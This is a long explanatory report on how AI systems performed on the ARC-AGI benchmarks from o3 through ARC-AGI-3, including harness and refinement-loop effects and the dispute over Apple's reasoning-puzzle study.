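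Suppose the model solves an equation in 4 of 16 attempts, and in 3 of those 4 it checks its answer by substituting it back into the equation. Training makes such checks more likely on later problems, although nobody told the model to check. Over many problems the model tends to write more, since a longer text gives it more chances to split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again.

Berman writes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that pretraining teaches a model which words sound correct, while reinforcement learning teaches it which words to write in order to be correct. Reinforcement learning is limited because it needs a checker and rewards a right answer even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

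### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize tested o3 with two amounts of computation, both chosen by OpenAI:

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

On the semi-private puzzles, o3 generated about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and cut the failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. That is a gain of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling of computation, half the rate of Greenblatt's program search, though gains are harder to achieve when scores are already high.

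Only the smaller run counted for the public track, which had a spending limit of $10,000. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. The estimate for the smaller run started at about $20 per puzzle, rose to about $200 and later fell to $26. By the latest estimate, the larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

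OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, but it left unclear how well the model would have done without that training. The closest evidence comes from the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, although the model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles anyway. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41 percent on the semi-private puzzles with low reasoning effort and 53 percent with medium.

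The drop doesn't measure the effect of the missing puzzles, because OpenAI had also changed the model, tuned it for conversation and allowed it less computation. But 53 percent is still well above the scores of models that write a single chain of reasoning, which had clustered around 30 percent.

### Program search, scale or massive trial and error

Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. He now called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and a change in kind. Consistent with his theory, he argued that o3, unlike earlier language models, could combine its stored programs into new ones. He regarded each chain of reasoning as a program in English that the model carries out as it writes. He thought o3 searches among many such programs, probably with a second model judging which are promising. He admitted that outsiders could only speculate about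 how o3 worked.

Chollet also described two ways o3 fell short of the program search he had proposed. You can run a Python program to check whether it reproduces the examples, but a model has to evaluate a plan written in English, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 relied on reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The second criticism may not last, because training on checkable answers doesn't require a person to write the reasoning.

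Believers in scale can describe the result without mentioning programs. OpenAI used more computation on a general method and got a higher score, without anyone having to write operations for grids. The same model solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and set records on programming tests, neither of which a solver built for ARC could have done. Sutton described this pattern, and Greenblatt had expected scale to solve ARC this way.

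The weakness of this reading is that "scale" no longer means larger pretraining runs, which had barely moved the ARC score. Chollet's reading depends on a mechanism that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. If o3 simply wrote several long chains of reasoning and took the most common answer, "program search" describes that process only loosely.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed with both readings that the result was progress. They argued that it was not progress towards AGI, because ARC puzzles share two features that most problems lack. A small, known set of operations is enough to express every rule, so a solver has to find the right combination but doesn't have to work out how to represent the problem. The solver can also test any rule on the example pairs before it answers. A system with enough computing power can therefore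 succeed by trying huge numbers of combinations.

Many real problems allow only one or a few attempts. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver's mistake may cause a serious accident. Pfister and Jud argue that a robot can practise in a simulation first only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it.

They have little evidence that o3 succeeded by massive trial and error. They rely on its cost and Chollet's guess about its mechanism. Nobody had given o3 a list of operations. The smaller run scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle, each 56,000 tokens long. That leaves room for many wrong guesses, but Greenblatt's system needed about 8,000 complete programs to solve half of an easier set. Their argument about checking is stronger because it applies however o3 works. A high score on puzzles that come with their own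 test cannot show how a system would perform without one.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, after more than three years of work. The new puzzles still use coloured grids and a handful of examples. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say they wanted puzzles that brute-force search could not solve. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. A brute-force search can quickly try every program with so few steps.

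The new puzzles therefore combine several ideas, usually on larger grids with more objects. Chollet and colleagues describe four kinds of combination:

- Several rules at once. In one puzzle the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape.
- Steps that depend on earlier steps, as when the position of each object depends on where the previous one went.
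- Rules that depend on context. A shape might go to the left or the right side according to the colour of its outline.
- Symbols that the puzzle itself defines. In one case, coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

This time the team also tested people in supervised sessions, paying 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles, with a $5 bonus for each one they solved. It dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people could solve. Occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles made no clear difference to the results. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle.

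Comparisons with AI often give the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 percent, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle. In individual attempts, people got 66 percent of the test grids right.

AI systems did far worse. These are semi-private scores from May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
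| Icecuber, 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet had suggested in December that o3 might score below 30 percent, and the released version scored about 3 percent. The team treats anything under 5 percent as noise. Icecuber's brute-force search failed on the new puzzles, but every other method failed equally, so these scores are little evidence of which method reasons best. They do suggest that o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 depended on that benchmark's rules being simple, as Chollet's distinction between shallow and deep recombination predicts.

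### Loops that evolve programs and instructions

By the end of 2025, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54 percent. ARC Prize (2025) called that year the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, revises it and repeats. Greenblatt's system had already done one round of this when it showed GPT-4o the errors in its best programs.

Berman had won the public track in 2024 with evolved Python programs. In 2025 he replaced Python with English, because he found that many ARC-AGI-2 rules made clumsy, fragile code. His new system uses Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI:

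1. Grok-4 writes 30 sets of plain-English instructions for turning the input grids into the output grids.
2. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each set on the example inputs. The harness scores the set by how many examples, or how many cells, come out right.
3. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately, after seeing a comparison of its results with the correct grids.
4. If that fails too, Grok-4 sees the five highest-scoring sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

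The system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the best unaided models then scored about 16 percent. It partly addresses Chollet's concern about programs written in English, because it tests them against the examples. This test is less exact than running code, since good instructions can fail if the model following them makes a mistake.

English may not have been essential. Imbue (2026) later scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with evolved Python programs. It asked the model to explain each rule in English before writing the code, and its harness gave the model an accuracy score for every example and a picture of the output with the wrong cells highlighted. Berman's difficulty with Python was probably due to the limits of the models he had.

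In both systems the language model itself stays the same. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes a system called SOAR that also learns from its attempts. For each puzzle, a model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 revisions. SOAR chooses the answer by a vote that gives more weight to programs that got more examples right. The researchers then train the model on a selection of these attempts and repeat the process.

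Most attempts fail, which leaves few good programs to learn from. SOAR creates more examples by changing the puzzle to suit the program. Suppose the rule is to keep the most common colour, but a program keeps the largest connected shape. The program's outputs are wrong for that puzzle, but SOAR can replace the puzzle's outputs with them to make a new puzzle that the program solves correctly. DreamCoder made up its practice puzzles in much the same way.

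Pourcel and colleagues ran models of several sizes in the same harness, an experiment that Greenblatt had not done. These are their scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model size (parameters) | One program | 6,000 programs, no learning | 6,000 programs, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.00% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| 32 billion | 1.50% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| 72 billion | 1.75% | 25.62% | 44.88% |
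| 123 billion | 2.50% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

Without learning, scores rose with model size up to 32 billion parameters and very little after that. Learning added about 20 points at every size, and a vote among all the models reached 52 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model with learning scored higher than the 123-billion-parameter model without it.

Two details weaken this evidence against relying on size. The models up to 32 billion parameters were specialised for code and the two larger ones were not, which may explain why the curve flattens. The small model was also trained on programs the larger ones wrote. At an intermediate stage, it scored 19.9 percent when trained only on its own attempts and 33.0 percent when trained on all the models' attempts.

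### Loops around commercial models

A small company called Poetiq put a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro without retraining it. The Decoder describes how the harness has the model propose a solution, evaluates the feedback, has the model refine its answer, and audits the result before submitting it. ARC Prize verified the outcome on ARC-AGI-2:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
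| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |

This is a clean comparison because it uses the same model with and without the harness. The loop added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. Such a loop still needs a capable model, since it can only select and repair ideas the model can produce.

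Later in December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also reached about 54 percent, without Poetiq's harness. ARC Prize had just predicted that AI companies would build such loops into their own products, and to some extent they already had. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer after 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize interprets the longer reasoning as a longer program with more rounds of exploring and checking, even where a puzzle doesn't need them.

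Costs also fell quickly. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). That nearly matched the smaller o3 run of eleven months earlier at about a fiftieth of the cost, even on the $26 estimate. Chollet had expected such a drop, and it greatly weakened the objection that o3 succeeded only because OpenAI could afford to spend so much.

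### Loops in a network's weights

The 2025 ARC Prize contest again excluded commercial models. Entrants had 12 hours on four graphics chips to solve 240 puzzles offline. A team called NVARC won with 24.0 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle. The $700,000 grand prize required 85 percent. The team added a large amount of synthetic practice data to the ARChitects' test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* counts test-time training as a refinement loop too, because each round slightly improves the weights that encode the solution.

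The prize for the best paper went to a much smaller system. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only two layers and 7 million parameters, with no pretraining on text. It works on three sets of numbers, which represent the input grid (x), a draft of the answer (y) and a scratchpad (z):

1. The network updates the scratchpad six times, using x, y and z.
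2. It updates the draft answer once, using y and z.
3. It does both steps twice more, which completes one round.
4. It carries the new y and z into the next round, for up to 16 rounds.

In training, the software compares the draft with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. At test time, the network answers about 1,000 recoloured, rotated and shifted versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answers. Training took about three days on four high-end chips. The model scored 44.6 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 ones. In the paper's comparison, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent. Grok-4, the largest model listed, beat the tiny network with 66.7 and 16.0 percent.

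Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analyzed a public copy of the model that scores 40 percent. Without the vote among 1,000 versions, it scored 29.25 percent. The model reached nearly all of its accuracy after the first recursion step, scoring 38.25 percent then and 40.5 percent after the fourth. On this benchmark, the loop may therefore matter more for training the network than for solving a puzzle.

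They also found that the model scored zero when they replaced each puzzle's identifying label with a different one. This happens because the network isn't given the example pairs when it answers. It learned from them during training and stored what it learned under the label, so the label is its only clue to the rule. Roye-Azar and colleagues compare this to a hash table, Chollet's own example of skill without intelligence. The comparison is a little harsh, because the model still has to learn each rule from a few examples before it can store it, but it cannot solve a new puzzle without more training.

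CompressARC, another prizewinner, trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle alone. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. This is impressive by Chollet's measure because the network has almost no experience to draw on, although its developers' design choices count as built-in knowledge.

Looping a tiny network has not yet matched large pretrained models on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) improved on the original model by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, to about 50 percent, but by only 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, to about 8 percent.

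### Knowledge and a checkable signal

ARC Prize argued from these results that existing methods could reliably automate a kind of task, with no new science, if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the task gave a feedback signal that a computer could verify. Its other examples from 2025 came from mathematics and programming, which meet both conditions: gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a world programming championship.

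The first condition goes back to Chollet's view of language models. ARC Prize found it strange that a model's ability to reason depends on what it knows, since people can reason about things that are new to them. The second condition is much the same as a point made by Pfister and Jud, who doubted that success on checkable puzzles would carry over to problems with no way to check the answer.

Berman noticed the same dependence in the failures of reasoning models. He describes a model that reasoned for 20 minutes, called an obviously lopsided object symmetrical and could not recognize the mistake when corrected. Berman thinks that models learn logic separately for mathematics, code and other subjects, with only partial transfer between them. He accepts Chollet's definition of AGI but expects training to fix this problem if it can teach reasoning as a separate skill.

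ARC Prize suspected that knowledge was also raising scores on its own benchmark. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model had written "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that a model could overfit even to a benchmark with secret puzzles, if those puzzles were similar enough to the public ones. It could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

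The colours show that the model recognised the format, but not that it knew the hidden rules. A person who had practised on the public puzzles would also do better on the private ones. To measure how much familiarity with the format helps, one would have to give the same model equally hard puzzles in an unfamiliar format and compare the scores.

In December 2025, ARC Prize described the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 as mainly an engineering problem and the efficiency gap as one that needed new ideas. The accuracy gap closed within months. IntuitionLabs gives scores of 83.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think, and systems that wrote and tested programs scored above 85 percent. Either better reasoning or greater familiarity with the puzzles could have produced this rise. ARC Prize was already building a benchmark in a new format, using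 interactive games that no model had seen.

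## March to September 2026: ARC-AGI-3 goes from under 1 percent to human level

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for the leading AI models. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to work out that the goal is to recreate a small picture in the top left corner, and that the way to do it is to turn a bucket the right way and then dip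 it in paint.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. As in the older puzzles, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report, names four abilities that a player needs:

- exploration, or acting in order to find things out
- modelling, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next
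- goal-setting, or working out what counts as winning
- planning and execution, including changing course when a plan fails

The grid puzzles had mainly tested modelling, because they gave the solver all the evidence at the start and told it what to produce.

The designers also tried to close loopholes in the earlier benchmarks. To rule out brute force, they ran random players for up to a million moves and aimed to reject any level after the tutorial that such a player would win more than once in 10,000 tries. To keep the games distinct, they borrowed Chollet's idea of measuring a task by the length of the shortest program that solves it. If one program could play two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. They kept 110 of the games secret and made them unlike the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

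The format partly addresses Pfister and Jud's objection that ARC puzzles let a solver check any number of guesses before answering. In these games, checking a guess requires moves that count against the player's score.

### How people did

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco, and about ten people tried each game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100 percent means only that every game met this requirement.

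ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games. Players completed the whole game in 145 of them (42 percent). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

### The scoring formula

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took. The human baseline, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An AI that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for any length of time between them.

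If the baseline for a level is 40 actions and the AI takes 50, it scores (40/50)², or 64 percent. With 80 actions it would score 25 percent. ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the baseline, in this case 200 actions, when it would score 4 percent.

Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. If the AI scores 100, 64 and 25 percent on the first three levels and then gets stuck, its score for the game is

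(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 14 percent

The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

This AI has finished half the levels and scores only 14 percent. A forum commenter, momom2, complained that the metric guarantees high human scores, penalizes performance below human level and doesn't show performance above it. The complaint about human scores has some merit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The Decoder reported that the baseline was even stricter at launch, when it came from the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later changed it to the median, which raised scores by about half a point.

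Even allowing for the metric, the models did badly at launch. With the revised baseline and the Standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok-4.20 0.10. In a set of 55 six-level games, a model would get about 0.5 percent by finishing only the first level, which is a tutorial, in six games with as many actions as people take, or in all 55 games with three times as many.

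A much simpler program had done better in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. But ARC Prize found that random search could win some of the preview games too easily, so it tested the final games heavily against random players.

### How the models failed

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent, again with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of their runs on the public games. The team wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring patterns.

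The most common failure was that a model made a correct observation but never used it to form a larger rule. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one action turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for painting the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 identified ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In other runs the models treated the games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and used their moves to test rules that did not apply. Chollet had described language models as fetching a stored program when they need to build a new one, and these runs fit his description well.

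In the remaining pattern, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them. It scored 2.04 percent for the game, because the first of seven levels is worth little.

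Opus tended to settle early on a theory and act on it even when the theory was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

The Standard harness may have contributed to GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI later pointed out that it discarded its models' hidden reasoning after every move, so a model could see its past actions and short notes but not the thinking behind them. GPT-5.5's explanations also came from a special test mode, because it did not show its reasoning in normal runs.

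### Eight months of scores

Progress was slow until July. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score on 30 June as 1.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the main later results, all for the semi-private games, with dates from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
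| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize's list of results does not show which harness produced each score. The harness label for GPT-6.2 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95 percent must be the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100 probably came from that harness too. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two between these models mean little.

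Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 percent, and news coverage compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own reporting had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in eight weeks.

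Another misleading comparison put GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 30.16 percent. OpenAI had measured its model's score on the public games, using its own memory settings. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the secret ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games, which was better than its score on the secret ones.

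The list also contains some evidence about scale. Anthropic released three models within six weeks. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Haiku 5.5, from its smallest and cheapest line, scored 2.82 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from its middle line, scored 72.44 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest, scored 97.72 percent. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores were much closer together, at 61.3, 83.9 and 93.8 percent. A believer in scale would expect this pattern if larger models cope better with unfamiliar games. But the models differ in training as well as size, and they may not all have had the same harness.

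### Astra's notes

Astra could choose what to write down for later turns. According to ARC Prize, it made up a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. In s5i5, a game about mechanisms with parts that grow and shrink, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. Elsewhere it matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In wa30 it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

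With notes like these, a model can avoid the failures seen in the spring, such as when Opus 4.7 discovered what the controls in cd82 did but never combined those findings. Astra's notes record the state of the game, the effects of the controls and the next steps in a form that makes them easy to combine.

Claude Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder reports that in July it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Astra's notes stood out for being precise and dense.

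Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, took the notes as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of a world. The notes also fit Chollet's theory, because the system approached a new problem by building a small formal description of it and reasoning from that description.

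Supporters of scaling can argue that the notation seems to have come from training. OpenAI credits Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not mention a separate symbolic component. If a general model invents a notation because it helps the model win, developers don't have to build symbolic reasoning in, much as Sutton argued. Marcus complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, so outsiders cannot be sure that training is the whole explanation.

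The notes are also not programs. ARC Prize describes them as shorthand rather than a full programming language, and no interpreter runs them, so Astra itself has to work out what a plan will do. Chollet had the same reservation about the English "programs" he attributed to o3. The notes didn't hold everything Astra needed, either. At the same reasoning effort, its score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter, which also kept its hidden reasoning.

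Nobody has shown how much the notation contributes. One test could be to have Astra play the same games but keep its notes in ordinary prose. If its score stayed the same, the symbols would be a convenient way to write down what the model could represent without them. A sharp fall would be much better evidence for the neurosymbolic reading.

### Fewer moves than people

After the 2025 preview, ARC Prize wrote that people and AI differed clearly in action efficiency. It expected that even an AI able to finish the games would still need far more exploration than a person.

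This turned out to be wrong. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Brute-force programs still waste moves, but ARC Prize now describes the leading models as almost all-or-nothing: once they understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

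The baseline was fairly demanding because it excluded everyone who failed to complete the level. But the comparison favours a system that thinks for a long time before each move. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working it out. The players earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to use fewer.

Action efficiency also covers only part of Chollet's measure of intelligence. Counting moves accounts for the experience a player gets from the game but not for what the player knew beforehand, and Astra had trained on a huge amount of material.

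Astra may even have been trained on games much like these. The technical report warned that developers could train models on large numbers of generated lookalikes, and ARC Prize suspected that something similar had happened with the grid puzzles. Its analysis of Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained the model this way. Keeping the test games secret and unlike the public ones makes this approach harder, but a developer who generated enough games might still cover many of the test games' rules.

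Even if Astra's skill at new games is entirely genuine, the games are a narrow kind of problem. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, each level has a definite end, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A new employee, by contrast, deals with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully defined. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

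The runs were also expensive. Astra's 99.9 percent score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, plus the bonus. If they finished 42 percent of the games, as they did in the public set, each completed game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell quickly after o3, so this gap may not last long.

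## 2025 and 2026: measuring what the model adds and what its tools add

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, with the same weights. The case for scale depends on much of the success coming from the model, while the case that tools or program search are essential depends on much of it coming from what surrounds the model.

### Changing one thing at a time

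The basic experiment uses four combinations: an older and a newer model, each with and without a tool. Besides the separate effects of the tool and the model, it shows whether the tool helps both models equally:

interaction = (new model with tool − new model alone) − (old model with tool − old model alone)

Suppose the old model scores 10 percent alone and 20 percent with a code interpreter, while the new one scores 30 percent alone and 80 percent with it. The interpreter adds 10 points to the old model's score and 50 to the new one's, so the interaction is 40 points. Of the total rise of 70 points, from 10 to 80, the interpreter seems to contribute 10 if the developer adds it before upgrading the model and 50 if the developer adds it afterward. Both figures are valid, because 40 of the points appear only when the new model has the tool. The split is the same in either order only when the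 interaction is zero. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one model cannot reveal the interaction.

Final scores can also hide how a tool helped. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that a code interpreter raised models' accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but that their reasoning became shallower and grew less coherent the more often they used it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studied six models with image-inspection tools and intervened in their runs to test whether they used what the tools returned. Some models ignored the results, and others used them but called tools without a sensible plan. A minority of runs, in which the model used its tools well, produced most of the average gain.

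### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about testing models without tools began at Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, which a simulator then checked.

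Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Even with the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size on both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. The researchers suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

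Replies appeared within weeks. One was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also attributed failures on the disk puzzle to the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models produced a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

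The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those sizes, but the one about length explains less. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replies that models sometimes stop early on purpose, and cites outputs that include statements to that effect, but this doesn't explain wrong moves. With three pairs of people, the river puzzle has an 11-move solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce only about four valid moves. Yet it made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few examples of the river puzzle. If so, its failure is what one would expect from Chollet's view of language models.

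Asking for a program also changed the task. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorized the program, and something other than the model still has to run it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, called the collapse an "agentic gap", meaning that it came from restricting the models to text. Testing that explanation required giving models the same puzzles and a way to run code.

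### The retest with an interpreter

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) did this in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion* with two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning versions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded with nine disks, nine blocks, or nine checkers of each colour.

| Model | Hanoi, no tool | Hanoi, Python | Blocks, no tool | Blocks, Python | Checkers, either way |
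|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, access to an interpreter determined the results, and the choice of model had no effect. In another condition, the models wrote code and then worked through it themselves, and all of them failed at nine disks. The improvement therefore came from having Python run the code, as it had for Codex on word problems in 2022.

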